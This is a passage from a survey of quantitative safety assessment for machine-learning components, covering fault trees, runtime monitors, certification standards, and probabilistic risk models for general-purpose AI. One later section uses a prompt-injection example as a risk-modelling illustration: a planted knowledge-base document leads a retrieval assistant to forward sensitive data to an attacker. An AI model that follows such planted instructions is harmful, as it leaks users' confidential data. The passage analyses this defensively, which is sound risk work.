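For a fault tree, an assessor would instead need to know what share of dangerous misreadings SafeML catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider false alarms non-disruptive because the fallback is cautious. That may be right for a single vehicle, but repeated false alarms would keep breaking up a platoon and defeat its purpose. The assessor would also have to analyse each change of mode as a new event.

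### Comparing the model's errors with the tolerable risk

How much protection a model needs depends on the size of its errors relative to the target. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases, illustrated here with numbers for a function that is allowed to fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour.

| Dangerous model errors per hour | Compared with the limit | What the designers have to do |
|---|---|---|
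| 10⁻² | Much larger | Add an independent safeguard that stops all but one in 1,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Similar | Keep model errors and engineering faults together below the limit |
| 10⁻⁷ | Much smaller | Follow the existing engineering standards |

In the second case, Delseny and colleagues allow the model to control the dangerous function directly, provided the system also has the protection against double or triple failures that the standards require.

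The third case is hard to prove. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence takes 30 million failure-free hours, so developers can realistically claim the third case only when the limit is lenient. A model with 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour would fall in the third case if the limit were 10⁻³, as it is for the sign alert, but in the first case if the limit were 10⁻⁹. For most demanding uses, the first case is therefore the one to plan for.

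### A simple monitor with a veto

The safeguard can be much simpler than the model. In a car, a learned planner might choose the speed while a few lines of conventional code compare each command with a radar measurement and brake if the gap gets too small. This check does not depend on why a command is wrong. ECSS calls this a safety cage, a set of rules that intervene while the system is in a warning state and can still avoid a catastrophe. A rule can either block a change or force one. Delseny and colleagues describe a related design that switches from a neural controller to a less capable controller with high assurance.

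A monitor also makes the evidence easier to collect. If the planner gives dangerous commands at a rate of 10⁻² per hour and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Supporting that rate directly would take 300,000 hours without a failure. The developer can instead support the planner's rate with 300 hours without a dangerous command, and the monitor's miss rate with a simulator test in which it stops all 3,000 deliberately dangerous commands. Each result has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

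The shortcut works only if the deliberate commands resemble the planner's real mistakes. If the planner errs mainly in heavy rain, and rain also weakens the radar, the monitor will miss more than one in 1,000 of those mistakes.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose its hardware fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour and a technician checks it every 1,000 hours. A failure then goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action for 10⁻⁶ × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. This raises the combined rate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, above the limit. An automatic check before each trip would solve this.

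A veto works best against dangerous actions that a simple rule can recognise, and is less useful against omissions. No simple rule applied to the image can show that the sign detector has missed a sign, although a monitor with an airport map and satellite positioning could. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers usually choose machine learning because no conventional method performs as well. The monitor doesn't have to match that performance, but it needs an independent way to recognise danger.

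The monitor also has to meet the assurance requirements that would otherwise apply to the model. In the European space standards (ECSS), software for a function with catastrophic consequences belongs to category A, the strictest. A suitable safeguard lowers it to category B, but if the safeguard is itself software, that software belongs to category A. The ECSS handbook does not cover machine learning in category A, so under its guidance a software monitor for such a function has to be conventional.

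Finally, the assessor has to include the monitor's mistakes. A cage with very tight limits will stop the car even when a command is harmless. If it brakes unnecessarily once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious rear-end collision, the monitor causes 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, a tenth of the whole limit.

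## What do standards and regulators ask for?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The entry is in a table of software design techniques. The standard describes the technique as a program that forecasts and corrects faults in the equipment around it, following rules that developers derive from the specification and can check against it. Such a program resembles a 1980s expert system much more than a neural network trained on photographs, though engineers sometimes read the entry as a ban on neural networks. Developers may also use a technique that is not recommended if they give reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

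The standard's ordinary requirements are a bigger obstacle. They assume that people wrote the program from a specification, so reviewers can trace the code to requirements and testers can measure how much of the code their tests run. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that such coverage measures reveal little about a neural network. Every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage even if the network fails in fog. The developer can't offer a failure rate instead, because the standard's numerical limits apply only to random hardware failures.

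ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing standards and class II with additional methods, but they have no adequate set of methods for class III. The report also grades uses of AI by their influence on a safety function, from making decisions within it to having no effect on it. It sets no failure rate for any class, and as a technical report it contains advice rather than requirements. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

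### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards in cars caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. According to O'Brien (2025), an engineer at the assessment company exida, higher grades on the standard's A-to-D scale require stricter design and validation and a lower probability of hardware failure. At grade D, the usual target for random hardware failures that could violate a safety goal is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard prescribes development methods for software but doesn't set a failure rate for it.

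A car can also hit a pedestrian without any malfunction, because its detector never learned to recognise people in unusual clothing. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). They can come from an inadequate specification, performance limits or foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous, then tries to make the known hazardous and unknown hazardous groups small enough.

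To decide how much driving is enough, the manufacturer first chooses an acceptable rate of harm and justifies it, for example by comparison with human drivers. An annex to the standard shows how to convert this into a limit on the car's hazardous behaviour:

acceptable rate of harm = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm)

R is the highest acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour. Each of the three probabilities is conditional on the event before it. By the rule of three, testers need 3/R hours without the hazardous behaviour to be 95% confident that its rate is below R.

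Suppose the behaviour is unnecessary emergency braking, and the manufacturer accepts 10⁻⁸ serious rear-end collisions per hour. Another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 1% of those, and 10% of the resulting collisions are serious. One unnecessary stop in 10,000 therefore causes serious harm, so R, the acceptable rate of unnecessary stops, is 10⁻⁴ per hour. To show that rate, testers need 30,000 hours without an unnecessary stop, or 1.5 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h. Showing the accident rate directly would take 15 billion kilometres.

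Nearly all of this saving comes from the three probabilities, so they need as much scrutiny as the test results. Traffic statistics describe ordinary moments on the road, but a detector may be more likely to report phantom obstacles in heavy traffic, where someone is usually close behind. If the first probability is 50% instead of 10%, the distance rises to 7.5 million kilometres.

The annex gives an example method, but manufacturers may use others. Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025), in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, combine quantitative fault trees with statistical tests of whether safety metrics from simulation match those from real driving. They updated the approach after applying it to commercial autonomous vehicles.

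For a trained model, it can be hard to tell which of the two standards applies. A missed pedestrian falls under ISO 26262 if a programming error corrupted the network when engineers transferred it to the car's computer, and under ISO 21448 if the training data contained too few people in dark coats. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in late 2024 for AI in road vehicles, covers both kinds of cause. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, specifies and checks the datasets, analyses the remaining errors, argues that the resulting risk is acceptable, and continues monitoring after the car enters service. The specification sets no universal error rate, so the developer has to justify the chosen metrics and thresholds.

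Under ISO/PAS 8800, more components may also need such an analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* argues that complying with the standard means re-examining AI components that engineers had considered outside the scope of both older standards.

### Railways and nuclear plants

In European railway standards, as in IEC 61508, safety functions have tolerable failure rates, and software has to meet process requirements that depend on its SIL. The railway software standard EN 50128 advised against AI fault correction at higher SILs. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 and kept the emphasis on process. Braband and Schäbe's idea of counting a trained model's errors toward the limit for hardware failures would therefore depart from current railway practice.

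British nuclear regulators ask for evidence that safety software was developed using good practice, which they call production excellence, and for independent checks on the finished product. These checks can include statistical testing, as they did for the Sizewell B shutdown software. In principle, test evidence could be easier to get for a trained model than evidence of good development practice, because testers can run the model on millions of recorded inputs. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI. The principles start from existing nuclear standards and the consequences of an AI failure, and include no numerical failure limit for models.

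### EASA's link between metrics and safety

Aviation has the most explicit rule for deriving a failure probability from a model's test results. EASA's *Concept Paper* Issue 2 (2024) guides manufacturers seeking approval for a system with machine learning. It is not binding law, but EASA has based conditions in individual certification projects on its objectives. The acceptable risk is the same as for an equivalent conventional system.

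One objective, SA-01, requires a safety assessment that addresses whatever is specific to machine learning. If the assessment has to be quantitative, the applicant's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. EASA offers an example procedure, which would go roughly like this for the sign detector:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional software before and after it.
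2. List the failure modes, here a missed sign and a false detection.
3. Choose metrics that match them, such as recall and the false positive rate, and set provisional thresholds.
4. Convert the metrics into failure probabilities. The detector missed 60 of 2,000 signs, or 3.0%.
5. Add a margin for the difference between measured and true performance. With Hoeffding's inequality, 2,000 independent images and δ = 0.001, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, which gives 7.4%.
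6. Work out how later processing changes the result. For the alert, this means the rule that requires six detections in twelve images.
7. Find the parts of the ODD where errors concentrate, such as fog, and add safeguards or restrictions.
8. Derive the safety requirements.

If the margin in step 5 is too large to meet the requirement, the applicant can look for a tighter bound by constraining the training, or change the system's architecture. EASA also warns that the bounds concern average errors. Step 6 is the weakest point for the sign alert, because successive images tend to fail together. Redundant designs carry a related danger, so under the guidance applicants should check that supposedly independent components have uncorrelated errors.

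EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation. It cites Delseny and colleagues' discussion of the problem.

EASA's treatment of uncertainty differs from nuclear practice. EASA classifies gaps in the training data as epistemic uncertainty and addresses them through "learning assurance", its name for evidence that developers have controlled errors in the data and training. It classifies randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, as aleatory uncertainty, which applicants have to account for in any quantitative assessment. The NRC's guidance includes epistemic uncertainty about a failure rate in the calculation itself. Under EASA's scheme, a network trained on data without snow could have a low calculated failure probability, and the assessor would have to find the gap by examining the evidence about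 its data.

EASA expects a monitor to detect inputs outside the ODD and the rest of the system to keep the operation safe when they occur. It accepts that detection is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. After approval, the applicant has to record operational data, set thresholds that would reveal a loss of safety margin, and check that the assumptions about the ODD still hold. One way to do this is to update the original safety assessment with data from service.

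EASA also will not initially accept trained components at development assurance level A or B, the two most demanding levels, and it does not allow the level to be reduced for an item inside a trained component. Level C usually corresponds to a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A thousand aircraft could support that figure at 95% confidence with 300 failure-free hours each. Excluding levels A and B therefore keeps the numerical requirement testable, at least with a large fleet.

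### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. Its detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal would move similar ideas from a concept paper into regulation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the general standards cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

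EASA's proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning while in use, according to an EASA statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Applicants would need a comprehensive risk assessment before asking for authorisation.

EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Many current designs rely on a user being present to notice problems, and the safety assessment can no longer count on that safeguard. In an aircraft without a crew to notice a problem, for instance, a missing alert might no longer count as a minor failure.

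According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft could also allow an assurance level one step lower for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Traditional certification considers the effects of a system's failures and gives no credit for accidents it prevents. Such credit makes sense if the benefit is real, but a manufacturer would have to measure it as carefully as the failures. The draft would also let manufacturers gather data from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real inputs before anyone relies on it.

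EASA still wants AI assurance connected to the numbers used in safety assessment. Its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators included "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment" in its description of AI assurance (EASA 2026). Ryan reported that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal or issued the second, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* had given 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal.

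### A model that is correct or incorrect

The joint American and European standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, was also still a draft in October 2026, according to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which gave a target date of 31 December. The committee had aimed to publish it in June, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) treats failure differently from EASA's paper. A presentation of draft 7 states that a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It counts only the hardware that runs the model, and parts such as sensors and data links, as sources of random failure. This is the traditional view of software, although the committee's web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

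The draft addresses the model's errors through what the committee calls a performance-based approach, in which system-level requirements set thresholds for acceptable error. The developer then shows that the model meets those requirements and that the development process was sound. The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in service, up to development assurance level C.

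The draft standard's scope is slightly wider than EASA's for air traffic management on the ground, which uses different assurance scales. The draft includes systems up to software assurance level 2 on one scale and assurance level 3 on another, while EASA's 2024 guidance excludes both levels. A company could therefore follow the standard for a system at one of these levels, and EASA might still not accept the system.

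The FAA has a third position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely outputs agree with the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
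- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over all valid inputs

These include statistics that an assessor could use to estimate a failure probability, but the list does not specify how to do so.

| Text or regulator | Failure probability for the model | Performance metrics | Evidence of process |
|---|---|---|---|
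| IEC 61508 | No, numerical limits apply to hardware | No specific metrics for trained models | Yes |
| ISO 26262 | No, numerical limits apply to hardware | No specific metrics for trained models | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | A rate of hazardous behaviour for the vehicle function | Chosen by the manufacturer | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No fixed value | Chosen by the developer | Yes |
| EASA, Issue 2 | Yes, if the safety assessment is quantitative | Yes | Yes |
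| ARP6983/ED-324, draft 7 | No | Yes, with thresholds from the system level | Yes |
| FAA, case by case | Expected error, with statistical confidence | Yes | Yes, but the emphasis is on the finished model |

### What the difference means for an applicant

Suppose the sign detector has to find at least 90% of signs in individual images, and it finds 97%. Under the draft standard, it meets the requirement and can qualify as correct software. The 3% of signs it misses count as acceptable performance, so a fault tree that contains only random hardware failures has no event for them. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant has to convert the misses into a failure probability, add a margin, and include the result in the safety assessment.

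The two approaches can lead to the same design. Pai derived the 90% requirement from the alert's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, so the safety objective already allows for the misses. But if a developer chose 90% because the network could reach it, the draft's view of correctness would provide no protection unless the system-level requirements accounted for the remaining errors. If they did not, the assessor would have a complete argument for the hardware and a qualified model, but no estimate of how often the crew gets no alert.

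An applicant can use the same test of complete approaches to signs to support a failure probability for EASA and to justify a threshold under the draft standard. For the measurements the FAA wants, the applicant would also need to test sensitivity and behaviour outside the ODD. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without agreement between the authorities, manufacturers may have to duplicate certification work at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings.

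### Has anyone certified a learned component?

The best-documented American case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk first case (development assurance level D) because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford says the approach is to verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, whatever technology it uses.

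Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved a means of compliance, which is an agreed way to show that equipment meets the regulations. This approval does not authorise the equipment itself.

The case also does little to settle the dispute over failure rates, because the FAA requires no calculated probability at level D, which normally covers minor failures. Approval of an altitude adviser therefore gives little indication of whether the FAA would accept a measured error rate as a basic event in the fault tree of a more critical system.

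The Swiss company Daedalean developed a camera system that uses a neural network to warn pilots of small aircraft about other traffic. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that approval was expected by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that EASA's first formal approvals of AI applications were likely by the end of 2025. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then cited EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, in giving early 2026 as a possible date for an AI-based traffic detection system. None of these reports confirms that EASA granted the approval. Ryan's September 2026 article on EASA's AI conference describes demonstrations and draft rules but no certified product, though the article is short and could have left out an approval.

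## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI systems?

An assessor can list the ways the sign detector fails because it has only one job. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot that also writes code, searches the web and operates other programs, because people might use it for purposes as different as nursing, writing fiction and committing burglary.

General-purpose AI systems lack much of what the earlier calculations relied on. If the system has no fixed function, no particular event belongs at the top of the fault tree. If users can type anything, nobody knows how probable each input is, so an assessor cannot use Pai's formula for the probability of failure. There is no agreed list of failures either, because such a system can also do harm by doing what its user asked, as when a chatbot writes effective malware for a criminal.

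The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define this term. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for these systems as being at an early stage compared with other safety-critical sectors.

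### Searching for hazards

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the system's properties, which they call aspects, instead of its function. They sort them into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of biology or computer security
- affordances, meaning what the system is connected to and can do there, such as internet access
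- impact domains, where the harm would occur, such as people's health or privacy

For each aspect of the system, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it could plausibly get while everything else stayed the same. Each answer should cover harm from both competence and incompetence. For reasoning ability, the researchers' examples include a clever new scam that steals about $20 million and a faulty model of cause and effect that leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. In a more thorough assessment, the assessor also considers combinations of aspects, since knowledge of security flaws is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

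This search is more systematic than testing for a few well-known dangers, but Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim that it finds every hazard. They chose to cover many hazards roughly rather than analyse a few in depth.

### From a planted document to a data leak

For each hazard, the assessor traces a pathway to the harm. One of the researchers' examples is an AI assistant that looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers.

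| Stage of the pathway | In this example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its knowledge base |
| First hazard | An attacker submits a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document |
| Propagation | While answering a routine question, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Final hazard | It forwards sensitive data to the attacker |
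| Impact domain | Privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

The table works like an event tree when read from top to bottom. The assessor should also work backwards from the breach, as in a fault tree. To leak data, the assistant needs access to the data, a way to send it out, and something that prompts it to do so. The prompt could be a planted document, but it could also be an email that the assistant reads. Blocking messages to unknown addresses would protect against both.

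The assessor then estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone tries this attack within a year, a 30% chance that the assistant follows the planted instructions, and a 25% chance that the leak gets past the company's checks on outgoing data. The probability of a breach is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.5%.

The 30% might come from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wisakanto and colleagues mention a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts as an example of usable evidence. This is a rate per attempt, but the assessor needs a probability per year. If the attacker plants ten documents and each has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%. The probability of a breach then rises to 4.9%, even if the outgoing checks are as effective as before.

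### Bands and a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities misleading for unprecedented events, so the assessor chooses one of nine likelihood bands. The highest band covers probabilities from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers those below 1 in 10¹². The assessor also chooses one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A fixed table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

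For every scenario, the assessor records the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. Team members make separate estimates, discuss large differences, and use the highest remaining estimate. The final report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects.

The bands are very wide. Seven of them cover the eleven powers of ten between the extremes, so the average band spans a factor of 37. The formula for the severity levels makes each upper limit between 34 and 233 times the one below, before rounding. Two scenarios with the same severity and likelihood levels could therefore differ more than a thousandfold in expected harm.

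Reporting the highest level also makes the result depend on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. Suppose ten independent pathways to the same harm each have a probability of 5%, which is below the top likelihood band. The probability that at least one occurs is about 40%, which is within it. An assessor who describes the pathways as one scenario will therefore report a higher risk than one who lists them separately.

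### Asking experts to interpret benchmarks

The assessor still needs a source for numbers such as the 20% and the 25%. Researchers at the organisation SaferAI and elsewhere ask experts to derive them from benchmark results.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large American company. A criminal gang has already tricked an employee with a phishing email and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success at this step without AI at 25%.

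The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, in order of how long the fastest human team took to solve them. For each task, they estimated the gang's chance of success with an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They discussed their estimates in two groups and then revised them. The table shows the revised estimates for four of the tasks.

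| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

The researchers report an overall chance of success of 30–35% with early-2025 models and 40–65% with a model that has mastered the benchmark. The numbers for the harder tasks come from only five people.

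Group A argued that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that writing real malware means handling many connected problems at once, which isolated puzzles do not test. On the 244-minute task, Group A's average rose from 52% before the discussion to 58% after it, while Group B's fell from 34% to 33%. Each group heard only its own side, so some of the final gap may come from how the researchers divided the experts.

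### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. In each, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

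They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, using crime data, case studies and experts' comments. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a test in which the team gave one reviewer falsified estimates, and the reviewer objected to three of them. The objections show that the reviewer was paying attention, but they are weak evidence that the real estimates are right.

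The team then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and nine agreed. For each factor and level of AI capability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. After a discussion led by superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), the experts revised their answers.

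The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked it. The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, whose stated uncertainty therefore had little to do with how far they were from the group.

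Multiplying the factors magnifies differences between the experts' estimates. An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20% expects about twice the damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), while one who thinks AI doubles each factor expects 16 times the damage. In each run, the simulation that combines the estimates takes all the factors from the same expert, so it preserves any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others.

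To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's estimate.

The simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven scenarios and reduced it in two. Their explanation for the decreases was that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, and a narrower range can lower the expected damage even if AI changes nothing. It can leave out very high values, a few of which can raise the mean a lot, as with the camera's failure rate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their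 exact numbers for decisions, and AI models have improved considerably since October 2025.

### A probability as a threshold

Some of the researchers who wrote the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues have proposed using a Bayesian network to decide whether a risk is too high. They start from the factors that determine the overall danger, including the state of defences, whereas the scenario method starts from the steps of a particular attack. If the calculated probability exceeds a limit, the developer might have to pause deployment or undergo an audit.

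California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1% a year on the probability of such an event. An assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a model has the dangerous capability and a 70% chance that defences are strong. With the capability, the event has a probability of 5% if defences are weak and 1% if they are strong. Without it, the probability is 0.2%. The total is

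0.6 × (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%) + 0.4 × 0.2% = 1.4%

If better security raises the chance of strong defences to 95%, the total drops to 0.8%, which is below the limit, even though the AI model hasn't changed. But if the probability with strong defences is 2% instead of 1%, the total is 1.4% again. A regulator would be relying on a number that experts can hardly estimate to within a factor of two.

The network also cannot represent feedback directly, because its arrows cannot form a loop. If an attack leads to better defences, which lead to new kinds of attack, the modeller has to add a separate set of events for each time period.

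### What kind of probability this is

The sign detector's miss rate of 3% comes from counting misses in a test. The 33% and 60% for the malware gang are structured judgements about a hypothetical gang with a hypothetical AI model. They make sense as subjective probabilities, but they are not measured failure frequencies.

Reactor assessors also use judgement, but they can combine it with records of burst pipes and stuck valves. The AI catastrophes these models are meant to cover have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented, so assessors have little data to extrapolate from. If they enter a judgement based on so little data into a fault tree alongside measured rates, the result is also a judgement.

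Experiments can check some of the steps. In an uplift study, researchers give people a task with or without an AI model and compare how many succeed. If 40 teams attempted the malware step with AI, the result would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish Group A's 60% from Group B's 33%. The result would apply to real gangs only if the volunteers resembled them and the simulated company resembled their targets.

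### What the workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the resulting list of open questions. Several concern the calculation itself:

- **Structure.** Researchers do not agree on whether fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks suit a given risk, and results from different structures are hard to compare.
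- **Dependence.** Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most current models assume independence, though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Multiplying the two probabilities then makes a successful attack look too rare, just as it does for joint failures of two sensors that both work badly in fog.
- **Evidence.** Incident reports rarely record what AI contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, data on attacks without it will also become scarce.
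- **Estimators.** Few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Superforecasters might replace some of them. Language models are cheaper, but they would be judging the dangers of systems like themselves.

Participants generally wanted updates after important changes, such as a much more capable model or a new type of attack, not only on fixed dates. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge those models. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Developers may also need legal protection before they disclose a danger that nobody has yet fixed.

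The participants expected the field to need several models for each problem. Two models might give different estimates of the damage in dollars but still be enough to choose a safeguard, if the same one reduces the damage most in both.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

Most developers test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set capability level. Murray and colleagues object that this does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. A quantitative risk model also shows where people disagree. In the pilot, the main disagreement was over whether hacking puzzles resemble real malware development, which researchers can investigate. They can then replace that one estimate in the risk model and recalculate the rest.

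Critics can answer that the list of scenarios is never complete. Workshop participants accepted that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, or help to rank safeguards if the missing scenarios would not change the order. But it cannot show that a system is safe enough, which a developer must show to release it.

Human adversaries cause a different problem because, unlike hazards such as fog, they look for weaknesses and react to safeguards. Suppose attackers divide their attempts equally among three methods, which succeed 5%, 5% and 20% of the time, for an average of 10%. A new defence cuts the third to 1%. If attackers carried on as before, the average would fall to 3.7%, but sensible attackers will drop the third method and succeed 5% of the time. Modellers can include such reactions, which requires many more uncertain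 parameters, or assume that attackers always choose the best method available, which still misses methods that nobody has thought of.

The remaining objection is false precision. More detailed models can make this worse, since workshop participants doubted that the available data justify the extra detail. Bands and ranges help, but a reader may remember only "risk level 4" or "1.4%". Wisakanto and colleagues reply that an explicit order-of-magnitude estimate still supports decisions better than calling a catastrophe "plausible". Their argument is convincing when people use the estimate to compare options or find weak assumptions, but much less so when they use it to check whether a system meets a 1% limit and a reasonable change to one input can move the result from 0.8% to 1.4%.

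### Starting from a defined use

Khlaaf would avoid much of this difficulty by assessing a general-purpose model for specific uses rather than for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements. Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors define an operational design domain for AI systems, as carmakers do for automated driving. It would specify the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk. Each intended use would need its own assessment, because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences in a hospital than in a bank.

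Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, but some of them can be measured when the system has a defined use. A shop that uses a chatbot to handle refunds can collect real requests, write down what counts as a wrong decision, and have staff check the chatbot's decisions. If 3,000 representative and independent requests produce no wrong decisions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one in 1,000 on the error rate.

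The shop's operational design domain does not cover a criminal who uses the same model to write malware. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider how a system might leave its intended conditions, but the shop has no control over what other customers do with the model. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors can leave out such risks by choosing a convenient, narrow context. The developer therefore still has to assess misuse across all the model's users, using scenarios and expert judgement without a measured failure rate.
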